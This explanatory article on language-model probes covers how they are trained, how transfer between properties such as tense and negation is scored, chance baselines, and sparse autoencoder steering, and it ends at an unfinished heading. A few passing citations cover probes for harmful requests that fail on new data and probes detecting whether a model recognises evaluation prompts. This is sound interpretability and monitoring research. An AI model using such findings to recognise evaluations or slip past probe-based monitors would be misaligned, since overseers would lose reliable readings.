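# Transfer between linguistic probes: why a probe for one property can score above chance on another, and what that shows about shared representations

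## What is a probe, and what counts as transfer between properties?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property of a text from a neural network's internal activations. The network is usually a language model, a program that learns to predict words, and the property is something a linguist could mark on the text, such as tense or negation. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds at a given point in its computation. Sometimes a probe also predicts a property it wasn't trained on. For example, a probe for tense may separate negated from affirmative sentences better than chance, which could happen for several different reasons.

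A language model turns each word (or fragment of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector, drawing on the surrounding words, so "bank" has different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The vector for a word or sentence at a given layer is its representation. RoBERTa-base, one of the models in Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Researchers have to choose which vector to use for a whole sentence. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, mostly use the vector at the final punctuation mark, by which point the model has processed everything before it.

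### How a probe is trained

To build a probe for tense, researchers label sentences such as "The editor answered" 1 for past and "The editor answers" 0 for present. They run the sentences through the model and store each one's representation at one layer. They then train a classifier, called the probe, to predict the labels from the stored vectors, and test it on new sentences. Training adjusts only the probe, and the model stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. Researchers build a probe for negation the same way, labeling "The editor did not answer" 1 and "The editor answered" 0.

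In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a tense test with 100,000 training sentences from books, half past and half present. No main-verb form from the training set appeared in the test set, so a classifier could not pass by memorising that "answered" is a past form. A probe on sentence vectors from a network trained to translate English into German reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But a probe on a plain average of ready-made word vectors reached 89.1%. Verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the majority tense. The 90.5% score therefore shows that tense can be read from the vector, but it gives little evidence about what the translation network contributed.

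Information can also be present in a layer without being readable by a probe. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. Later layers cannot add information about the input, since they have only the output of earlier layers to work from, so the information was already present at the input in a form that a simple classifier could not use.

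### Linear, mass-mean and multilayer probes

A linear probe scores a representation h by its projection on one direction w, plus a constant b that sets the threshold:

p(past | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. The probe predicts "past" whenever w·h + b is above zero. Usually w and b come from logistic regression, which adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible.

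A mass-mean probe is a linear probe that skips this fitting. Its direction is the difference between two averages:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

For tense, μ₁ is the average representation of the past sentences and μ₀ is that of the present ones. Li and Kim first subtract the overall mean from every representation, which puts the threshold at zero. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for this probe because logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model encodes a property. If a second feature also varies in the data, along a direction not perpendicular to the property's, logistic regression tilts away from the property's direction to separate the classes more cleanly.

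This tilt can decide whether a probe transfers at all, as a toy case shows. Suppose a model represents tense and negation by two arrows of length 1, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. A past sentence adds the tense arrow and a present one subtracts it. A negated sentence adds the negation arrow and an affirmative one subtracts it. Two linear probes for tense then give these scores:

| Sentence | Tense | Negation | Mass-mean score | Logistic regression score (up to scale) |
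| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The editor did not answer. | past | negated | 3 | 1 |
| The editor answered. | past | affirmative | 1 | 1 |
| The editor does not answer. | present | negated | −1 | −1 |
| The editor answers. | present | affirmative | −3 | −1 |

Both probes sort the sentences perfectly by tense. If we score the probes against the negation labels instead, keeping the threshold at zero, both have an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

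AUROC separates them. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5 and it requires no threshold. The sentences in the table form four pairs, each with one negated and one affirmative sentence. The mass-mean probe scores the negated sentence higher in three of them, for an AUROC of 0.75, while the logistic regression probe stays at 0.5. If the arrows were at right angles, the mass-mean probe would also score 0.5, and at 120 degrees it would score 0.25, which is below chance. So the two directions can overlap even when accuracy on the second property is at chance, and whether transfer shows up can depend on which linear probe the researcher trained.

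A multilayer probe has at least one intermediate step between the representation and the answer. The simplest version in Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, g replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Such a probe can draw a bent boundary, so it could learn to pick out the sentences that are either past and negated or present and affirmative, which no single direction separates in the table above. It also has much more capacity to learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation.

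Researchers use steering to test whether the model uses the direction a probe has found, which none of these scores can establish. They add the direction to the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes. If a model relies on the tense direction, adding it during "The editor answers" should make a past-tense continuation more likely. Marks and Tegmark did this for truth in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as it does true ones. With directions learned from statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and mass-mean 0.77, although the two probes had very similar accuracy on the statements used for the test.

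### A short history

Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two studies of word vectors in 2015. It took a standard form between 2016 and 2018, first with Alain and Bengio's probes for vision networks and then with suites of linguistic tests, such as the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues. Doubts about the method became prominent in 2019, when Hewitt and Liang used control tasks, which have arbitrary labels, to check how much a probe could memorise. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, then trained sentence encoders on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, much of it due to the pretrained word vectors the encoders started from. Belinkov concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard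 to support, and that relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted are easier to defend. Researchers have kept using probes despite these doubts, and on much larger models. Li and Kim fitted mass-mean probes to 25 language models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. *LPASS* (2025) uses linear probes to detect vulnerabilities in code, and *Don't Ask* (2026) uses probes to examine what models' numeric reports about their own "wellbeing" or "focus" measure.

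### Experiments that go by the name of transfer

In frozen-probe transfer, a researcher trains a probe on one property, for example tense, and scores it on the labels for another, such as negation, with no further training. If the probe is linear, this tests whether the direction that separates past from present also separates negated from affirmative sentences. Repeating the test for every pair of properties gives a transfer matrix, with training properties in the rows and tested properties in the columns. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran such a test for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, looking for probes that succeed on their own property and drop to chance on all the others. A positive transfer result could be due to the test sentences as easily as to the model.

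Refitted-probe transfer is more permissive. The researcher keeps something that was selected or trained for tense (a set of units, some directions, a whole model) and trains a new probe for negation on top of it. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, did this with whole networks, comparing twelve training tasks by fitting new linear probes for nine target tasks. When the training dataset was held fixed, training a network on a task closely related to the target gave better results than training it on language modelling. This kind of experiment can show that whatever was kept for tense also contains enough information to recover negation, but not that the same direction serves both, because the new probe can use a different one.

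A probe used without retraining can perform much worse than a retrained one, even when the property does not change. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports on probes moved from a language model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. Without retraining, the probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about code and language identity. Retraining them on the same features restored their performance.

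Other researchers remove one property, such as tense, from the representations and test whether a probe for another, such as negation, becomes less accurate. Starace and colleagues do this with parts of speech. They average the representations of the words their probe classifies as verbs, subtract that average from the representations of nouns, and check whether the probe still recognises the nouns. If the model encoded the two categories independently, removing verb information should make the probe worse only at recognising verbs. The experiment tests whether the readout of one property depends on information removed with the other. However, removing one property may also remove others that merely correlate with it, a weakness of erasure methods in general that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Amnesic Probing*. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same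 units* (2025) studies sharing without a frozen probe, by selecting the units most relevant to each grammatical phenomenon and measuring how much the selections overlap.

All of these differ from testing a probe for the same property on new material, which many papers also call transfer. For example, a tense probe might be trained on novels and tested on news reports, or trained on English and tested on German. Such a test helps show whether the probe found tense or some quirk of its training sentences. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests on the model Gemma-3-4b-it scored 99.6% on data like its training data but 29.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies probes trained on English to other languages without retraining.

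*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) adds the condition that a transfer score is interpretable only if the probe works on the task it was trained on. This ought to hold for transfer between properties as well. In that study, probes for subject-verb agreement in four of seventeen languages scored at or below chance in their own language, so there was nothing to transfer to another.

Some experiments are borderline cases of transfer between properties. Li and Kim fit probes on sentences that follow or break one grammatical rule and test them on sentences that follow or break another. The labels are "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" both times, so in one sense the property is the same. But a probe could easily detect a wrong verb ending and miss a misplaced "ever", so it makes sense to treat these as tests between properties too.

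### Three candidate explanations

Suppose a probe for tense scores above chance on negation. One explanation is that the two labels are correlated in the test set, where past-tense sentences may be negated more often than the others. A probe that detects tense perfectly, and nothing else, would then score above chance on negation.

A probe's score also depends on its capacity, meaning how much the probe can learn by itself. A flexible probe can learn a labelling from incidental details, such as which words occur in a sentence, so a good score may reflect the probe's own learning more than any structure in the model's representations.

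The third is shared features, also called joint encoding, where the model represents both properties with the same directions or units. A probe for one property will then also respond to the other, as the mass-mean probe did with the two arrows 60 degrees apart.

Capacity affects frozen and refitted probes differently. A refitted probe trains on the negation labels, so with enough parameters and examples it can learn negation even if negation has nothing to do with tense. Hewitt and Liang argue more generally that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A frozen probe's weights are fixed before it is tested on negation, so its capacity can affect the result only through what it learned about tense. For example, a flexible tense probe might have memorised that "did" goes with the past, which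 could help it on negation because "did" appears in many negated sentences.

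## What score should a probe get on a property it knows nothing about?

If a frozen tense probe scores 56% on negation, we can interpret that score only by comparing it with what a probe with no information about negation would get. This baseline often differs from the 50% expected of a coin toss. Even where uninformed probes average 50%, a single one can score far above or below it.

### Why 50% is often the wrong baseline

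Unequal classes have the most visible effect on the baseline. Suppose 10% of the test sentences are negated, and the tense probe answers "past" for 20% of them, independently of negation. If we count "past" as a guess of "negated", the probe is correct on 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74% of the sentences. If a fraction p of the sentences is positive and the probe gives a positive answer on a fraction q, chance accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals 50% only if p or q is one half. The baseline would shift again if the two properties' labels were correlated in the test set, which can be checked from how often they agree.

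In *CHRONOLENS*, a study of parliamentary language in five countries, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) trained probes to sort sentences by speech act, or what the speaker is doing with the sentence, such as asking a question. The probes' accuracy was 0.95 to 0.97, but the most common class made up 0.84 to 0.96 of the test sentences, so a probe could score nearly as well by always giving the same answer. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy minus that of a probe trained on shuffled labels, was only 0.05 to 0.21 according to the paper's text. (Its table instead lists 0.55 for Italian and 0.59 for Turkish, so the values for English, German and Polish, 0.14 to 0.21, are safer to use.) The English tense probe was less accurate than the English speech-act probe (0.93 against 0.97) but more selective (0.50 against 0.21).

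The English speech-act results also show that the shuffled-label baseline can be too low. The probe had an accuracy of 0.97 and a selectivity of 0.21, so the shuffled-label probe scored about 0.76, below the 0.84 from always guessing the most common class. Fitting random labels makes a probe learn noise, which lowers its accuracy. It therefore makes sense to compare a probe with whichever baseline is higher. The speech-act probes beat the most-common-class baseline by 0.13 in English and 0.01 in Italian.

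Another problem is specific to transfer between properties, where the pairing of labels is arbitrary. Nothing about tense determines whether "past" should go with "negated" or with "affirmative". Swapping the labels turns an accuracy of 65% into 35%, and an AUROC of 0.65 into 0.35, so the two scores are equally informative and only the distance from one half matters. A researcher who always reports the larger score must do the same for the baseline. On 400 balanced test sentences, uninformed probes average 50% accuracy, but they average about 52% if the larger score is always taken.

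The sign does matter if the property stays the same and only the data change. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use. In one model, Nemotron3-49B, averaging the probe score over all the words of a prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onward. They interpret this as real separation with the sign reversed on that benchmark, which seems right. Since "evaluation" meant the same thing in both datasets, the reversal is a finding about the probe's direction.

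Scores below chance can also come from a mistake in splitting the data. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, worked with matched pairs of examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test example resembled a training example with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, and it rose to 56% when Yen kept both members of each pair in the same set.

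A frozen probe also keeps a threshold chosen for its training data. A common choice, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses, is the midpoint between the average scores of the two training classes. Suppose we test a tense probe on negation using only past-tense sentences, half of them negated. Nearly every score lies above the threshold, so the probe labels nearly every sentence "past" and its accuracy is about 50%. This can happen even if every negated sentence scores higher than every affirmative one, which would give an AUROC of 1. AUROC also doesn't depend on the class proportions, so it is usually the better measure for transfer between properties. Refitting the threshold on negation labels would also work, but then the probe is no longer completely frozen.

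These scores vary by chance because each comes from a limited number of sentences. On 400 balanced test sentences, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points, so about 95% of such probes will score between 45% and 55%. The AUROC of a guessing probe has a standard error of √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 200 of each, that is 0.029. Both formulas assume independent sentences. If all 400 sentences come from ten templates, the real uncertainty could be much larger.

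A transfer matrix repeats the test for every pair of properties. With 40 properties it has 1,600 cells, and a test at the 5% level will flag about 80 of them even if every probe performs at chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. At 400 sentences per cell, this raises the score needed for significance from about 55% to about 60%. Holm's method, which Li and Kim use, is slightly less strict because it divides by the full number of tests only for the smallest p-value, and by progressively smaller numbers for the rest. False positives also tend to cluster, because all cells in a row share a probe and all cells in a column share test sentences, so a whole row or column of high scores could come from a single accident.

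Choosing the best layer is a less visible form of multiple testing. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes for correctness in medical question answering, across four models and four styles of wording. With shuffled training labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. At the best layer, the averages for the four styles were 0.54 to 0.58, and the highest single value was 0.62. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, so choosing the best layer does not explain their performance. But a transfer score of 0.58 at the best of 30 layers would be no higher than shuffled labels can produce.

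### How a small overlap becomes a score

More test sentences reduce sampling error, but they don't change the overlap between directions. To see how much overlap matters, suppose the representations of negated and affirmative sentences form two round clouds with the same spread in every direction. Let d′ be the distance between the clouds' centres, measured in standard deviations, and θ the angle between the tense probe's direction and the line joining the centres.

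The probe's score depends only on position along its own direction. Along that direction the centres lie d′ cos θ apart, and each cloud still has a standard deviation of 1. Now draw one negated and one affirmative sentence at random. The difference between their scores averages d′ cos θ. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent draws add up. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so if the scores follow a bell curve,

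AUROC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove a more general version in which the spread can differ between directions. It replaces d′ cos θ with the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of the scores within each class.

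A d′ of 4 is a clear separation, and a probe aimed straight along the line between the centres would have an AUROC of 0.998. A probe with a cosine of 0.1 to that line is 84 degrees away from it, almost perpendicular, but would still have an AUROC of Φ(4 × 0.1 / √2) = Φ(0.28), or about 0.61. On a few hundred sentences, an AUROC of 0.61 would count as a significant transfer result.

A random direction overlaps much less. In a space with D dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is 1/√D. The model in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* has 2,304 numbers per vector, so the typical cosine is 1/48, or about 0.02. The AUROC is then about 0.52 or 0.48, depending on the cosine's sign, which is random.

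These numbers don't account for tense, which also varies across the test sentences and which the probe responds to most. Suppose tense is balanced, independent of negation, and also has d′ = 4, and that the probe points straight along the tense difference. In half of the random draws, the negated and affirmative sentences have the same tense, and the negated one scores higher with probability 0.61, as before. In a quarter of the draws, the negated sentence is past and the affirmative one is present, so the negated one almost always scores higher (0.999). In the remaining quarter, the tenses are reversed and the negated one almost never scores higher (0.005). The average probability over all draws is 0.56.

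| Cosine between the tense probe and the negation difference | AUROC on negation, tense held constant | AUROC on negation, tense varying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The last row corresponds to the earlier toy case, where the AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.75, because the sentences had no random scatter. The overlap is therefore easier to detect when tense is constant across the test set than when it varies.

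In real models, the plain cosine between two probes can be a very poor guide to transfer. Ying and colleagues trained probes on eight standard language tasks, including sentiment and topic classification, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested each probe on the other tasks. The cosine between a probe and the one trained on the test task explained only 6% of the variation in AUROC. When they weighted the cosine by how much the test data vary along each direction, it explained 94%. Two probes may differ greatly along directions in which the sentences hardly vary, which lowers their cosine but has little effect on any score. Computing the weighted cosine, however, requires labels for the second property.

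Applying probes for the same property to a different model shows how far real data depart from round clouds. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from them by further training. In the reasoning models, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by a little over 30 degrees. If only the cosine mattered, the old probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes. They kept 88% to 98%, and AUROC changed by at most 0.011. AUROC barely moved partly because the formula flattens out near the top. With d′ = 4, a cosine of 0.82 still gives an AUROC of 0.99, while near a right angle, where most tests of transfer between properties take place, a change of 0.1 in the cosine changes AUROC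 by about 0.11.

### Why unrelated properties can overlap

A model need not represent tense and negation along perpendicular directions. A space with 2,304 dimensions can contain at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model may well represent more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the extra features along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere with each other, but the interference is usually tolerable because most sentences involve only a small share of all features. Researchers disagree about how much trained models use superposition.

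Crowding alone doesn't explain large transfer scores, though. If a model spreads its directions evenly, the typical cosine between them stays at or below about 1/√D, no matter how many there are. In 2,304 dimensions that is again 0.02, which gives an AUROC of 0.52 or 0.48. A score of 0.61 would require a less even arrangement.

One likely source of unevenness is that most of the variation between sentences often lies along a small number of directions. If tense and negation both shift the representation mainly within the same 20 dimensions, two unrelated directions would have a typical cosine of 1/√20, or 0.22. With d′ = 4 and tense held constant, this gives an AUROC of 0.74. Such a score would reflect the overall distribution of representations and would not be evidence that the model treats tense and negation as related.

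Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) measured these cosines for 27 two-way concepts in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They computed a direction for each concept from pairs of texts that differ only in that concept, and then trained a linear classifier for each one. After scaling the directions and classifiers to length 1, they multiplied every direction with every classifier to get the cosines. In LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, the results were close to 1 where the concepts matched and close to 0 elsewhere. This is decent evidence that large overlaps are not typical, but they present the results as an image, in which a cosine of 0.1 would be hard to tell from zero.

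### Null distributions

Because the spread of real representations is hard to predict, researchers measure the baseline by scoring many uninformed probes on the same test. These scores form a null distribution, and a transfer score is interesting if it falls outside the range that contains most of them.

One way to get uninformed probes is to shuffle the tense labels of the training sentences, train as before, and score the result on negation. Shuffling breaks the link between sentence and label but keeps everything else, including the threshold rule. A mass-mean probe trained this way uses the difference between the averages of two random halves of the data. That direction is random, but it tends to lie along the directions in which the data vary most. So the null distribution already includes the overlap that comes from a few dominant directions, at least those in the training data.

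Drawing directions at random takes less compute because it requires no training. Heidari and colleagues used this control for their evaluation-awareness probes. For each layer of six models, they drew random directions and scored them on 100 evaluation prompts and 100 ordinary ones, over ten repetitions. The random directions' AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer, while the trained probes exceeded 0.7 at their best layer. They concluded that the separation is specific to the trained direction.

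Random directions would average an AUROC near 0.5 in any model, because a direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The average is therefore not evidence for that conclusion. The informative part of the control is how far the scores of individual directions fall from 0.5. Heidari and colleagues report narrow bands around 0.5, which supports their reading, although ten repetitions give only a rough idea of the extremes.

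Yen studied a model that splits biographies into single claims and sometimes replaces a deliberately altered year with the true one from memory. A probe trained on other conflicts between text and memory separated 108 such replacements from 62 faithful copies with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the middle 95% of random directions at the same layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91. Sampling error alone would produce a range of about 0.41 to 0.59, so nearly all of this width comes from the geometry. By a rough calculation, if d′ is 4, random directions would score this widely in a space of about 17 dimensions, whereas this model has 3,584.

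In Yen's study, the conclusion also depended on the choice of null. Yen compared the probe with 2,000 random directions at each of 21 layers and applied Holm's correction. Only the last layer remained significant when the directions were drawn evenly from the whole space or followed the spread of the probe's training data. No layer did when they followed the spread of the test claims. In an uncorrected comparison with shuffled-label probes, four layers stood out on this contrast. For a claim about transfer, the stricter comparison seems right, at least when, as here, the test set is small and almost any direction separates it.

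The number of uninformed probes limits how strong the evidence can be. With K of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so 100 shuffled-label probes can't produce a p-value low enough to pass a correction for 21 layers. A researcher needs about 32,000 uninformed probes for a single cell to pass a Bonferroni correction over 1,600 cells. That many is practical for random directions, which need only one projection each, but takes a lot of compute for probes that need retraining.

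A researcher can also change where in the sentence the probe reads. In "The editor answered", the tense doesn't appear until "answered". In a model that reads from left to right, a tense probe at "editor" can therefore beat chance only if earlier words help predict the tense. Li and Kim found that scores at a position of this kind stayed within 3 points of the null, and they used this result to justify requiring a margin of 5 points elsewhere.

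Unlike a tense probe, random directions and shuffled labels don't correspond to anything the model represents. If real features tend to share the same few dimensions, a probe for any real property might beat both nulls on negation. Tsatsos faced a similar problem and compared the rotation of the harmfulness direction with that of 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety. In a transfer matrix, the other cells in the same column can provide this comparison. If the tense probe scores 0.60 on negation and probes for sentiment, topic and number do too, the score is little evidence of a specific link between tense and negation.

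## Do probes for tense, voice, sentiment and topic pick up one another when the labels are controlled?

The most direct published test comes from Mueller and colleagues, who built a dataset in which the labels of different properties are unrelated. They wrote a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for choosing a value for each of four properties and then drawing words to match. Voice is active or passive, tense is present or past, sentiment is positive, neutral or negative, and topic is news, science, fantasy or "other". For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science, while "The event was explained in the recent report" is passive, past, neutral and news.

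The grammar produced about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. By default, the values of each property are about equally common and the properties are uncorrelated, but the researchers can set the correlation between any two values. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (over two billion). For each of the 11 values, they trained a separate logistic regression probe on the middle layer of each model, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The science probe, for example, is trained to distinguish science sentences from all others.

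### The transfer matrix

Each probe was nearly perfect on its own value and at chance on the values of other properties. The probes scored below chance on other values of the same property because those values exclude each other. A sentence about science is never a fantasy sentence, so every correct positive from the science probe is an error when the probe is scored on fantasy.

We can calculate a perfect probe's score in each kind of cell, assuming all values are equally common in the test set. The last column gives the score of a probe that predicts yes just as often, but at random.

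| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy of a perfect probe | Accuracy of random answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| past | past | 100% | 50% |
| past | passive | 50% | 50% |
| science | positive | 58% | 58% |
| past | present | 0% | 50% |
| positive | negative | 33% | 56% |
| science | fantasy | 50% | 63% |

For the science probe, a score of 50% is therefore below chance on fantasy, and a score of 58% is exactly chance on positive sentiment.

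The chance scores between properties are less informative than they look. If the tense probe is right about every test sentence, its answers are identical to the tense labels, and since voice is independent of tense, it must score 50% on voice. If it is wrong about 2% of the sentences, those errors can move its score on voice by at most 2 points. The same limit applies to any probe with 98% accuracy, no matter how the model represents the two properties. So if the labels are independent and every probe is nearly perfect on its own property, every probe must score close to chance on the other properties.

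If a tense probe with 98% accuracy scored 60% on negation, the tense and negation labels would have to agree on at least 58% of the test sentences. A probe can therefore score far above chance on another property only if the two properties' test labels are correlated or the probe makes many mistakes on its own property.

AUROC could have revealed more than accuracy. In the toy case at the start, the mass-mean probe for tense had an accuracy of 50% on negation but an AUROC of 0.75. However, Mueller and colleagues used logistic regression, and their training sentences varied in all four properties. A probe trained this way fits the data better if it ignores the other three properties, as in the toy case, so its AUROC might also have been close to 0.5 even if the model's own directions overlapped.

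*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a model represents a feature can, in principle, be almost perpendicular to the direction from which the feature can be read. Two different features can even have almost the same representation direction. The paper also shows that this can't happen if all the vectors involved have a length close to 1. It is an open question how often real models come near the extreme case.

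The matrix does show that each of these properties has a linear readout that the others hardly affect. The study included it to support the assumption that the properties can be read linearly at all.

### Correlated training data

Mueller and colleagues then correlated pairs of values in the training data but kept them independent in the test set. In one series, they oversampled positive sentences among those about science. In another, they correlated the past tense with the passive voice. They measured how strongly each probe's score correlated with the true label on the test set. A probe that had learned only its own property would do equally well however strongly the values were correlated in training.

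Probe performance held steady up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and then fell, with a sharp drop at 0.9 for past tense and passive voice. The listed correlations are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so the decline could begin anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

At a correlation of 1, no method could distinguish the two properties using the data alone. But at 0.9, two balanced labels still disagree on 5% of the sentences, and Mueller and colleagues point out that a couple of exceptions are enough in theory to distinguish them. The decline probably occurs because the probe can use passive voice as extra evidence for the past tense, which reduces its accuracy only on the few exceptions.

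Balancing the test set doesn't remove this problem, because it comes from the probe's training data. A tense probe that has learned to rely partly on voice will still do so on a test set where tense and voice are unrelated. It would then show transfer to voice even if the model represented the two separately. A researcher who wants to rule this out has to check the correlation in both the training and test sets. Weak correlations seem to be less of a concern, since training correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 had little effect.

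### Sparse autoencoders

So far this only concerns what can be read from the model. To find out whether the properties can also be changed separately, Mueller and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector h as a list of numbers f, usually much longer than h, and then tries to rebuild h from that list. Leaving out some constants, the simplest version computes

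f = ReLU(W₁h), ĥ = W₂f

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the numbers in f. The penalty pushes most of them to zero. Each position in f is called a feature, and each feature has its own direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value.

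Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to single concepts, because a sparse description of a sentence should include only the few concepts that apply to it.

Mueller and colleagues compared several autoencoder designs. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the largest feature values (128 in this study) and sets the rest to zero. In Pythia-70M, this left 97.6% of the features at zero, compared with 54% to 59% for the ReLU version above. A sparse shift autoencoder works on the difference between the activations of two sentences, so its features describe what changed from one to the other.

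The features appeared to be well separated. Most were informative about only one property, although each property was spread over many features. When the researchers trained probes on a limited number of features, the gains from adding more levelled off only at around ten for most designs, and hadn't levelled off even at 50 for the ReLU features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering a feature to change only its own property.

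### Steering one property shifts others

To test this, they picked the feature that correlated most strongly with each value, such as "past" or "science". They set it to five times its highest activation in the training data while the model ran. A second group of probes, trained on the final layer, then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. (Log-odds are the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, so they can keep rising as the probability approaches 1.)

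They summarise the side effects with two scores. Steering selectivity (unrelated to the selectivity of a probe) is the size of a feature's effect on its own value, divided by the summed sizes of its effects on the values of all other properties. Independence is the effect of a value's own feature on that value, divided by the summed effects that the features for other properties have on the same value. A score of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect, and there is no upper limit.

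These are the averages with a training correlation of 0.1:

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, steering selectivity | Gemma-2-2B, independence | Gemma-2-2B, steering selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A steering selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to about four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so on average each is roughly half as large as the intended effect. For the Top-K autoencoder in Pythia-70M, the average side effect is closer to 15% of the intended effect. Each additional property that researchers measure adds to the sum of side effects and so lowers the score, which is why scores shouldn't be compared between studies.

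The averages also hide some good cases. With the sparse shift autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B, the best value had an independence of 1.67.

Correlations in the training data don't seem to be the main cause of the side effects. When the training correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the steering selectivity of the Top-K features fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia-70M but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma-2-2B. The overall pattern of side effects stayed similar.

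Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the combined effect with the sum of the features' separate effects. The combined effect matched the sum almost exactly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every condition. The researchers call such features disjoint, meaning that neither changes the other's effect.

Features can have strong side effects without interacting. Suppose steering the "past" feature raises the log-odds of past by 3 and of passive by 1, while steering the "passive" feature raises the log-odds of passive by 3. If steering both raises the log-odds of passive by 4, the effects add exactly, so the features don't interact, even though steering "past" also makes the sentence more passive.

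Neither clean readouts nor the absence of interactions establishes that properties have separate mechanisms. A model might have a direction from which only tense can be read, and still have no convenient way of changing tense alone. Mueller and colleagues conclude that claims of independence need to be tested by changing one property and observing what happens to the others in the output. A transfer matrix, however clean, is therefore the wrong kind of evidence for such claims.

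I have two reservations about how much the steering experiment adds, though.

 

Mueller and colleagues steered autoencoder features, not the directions of the probes in the clean matrix, so the side effects could be specific to the autoencoders. The choice of features also matters. Earlier work they cite found that the features that detect a concept in the input were mostly not the ones that control it in the output. But when they chose features by their estimated influence on the output, the effects were larger and the scores slightly lower, so a poor choice of features is not the whole explanation.

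Some of the measured side effects could come from the final-layer probes used to measure them. Mueller and colleagues argue that these probes are not responsible, because they also had a clean transfer matrix. But that matrix records accuracies, so it only limits how often a probe's answer changes. The steering scores use log-odds, which can shift a lot without changing the answer.

### Evidence from natural text

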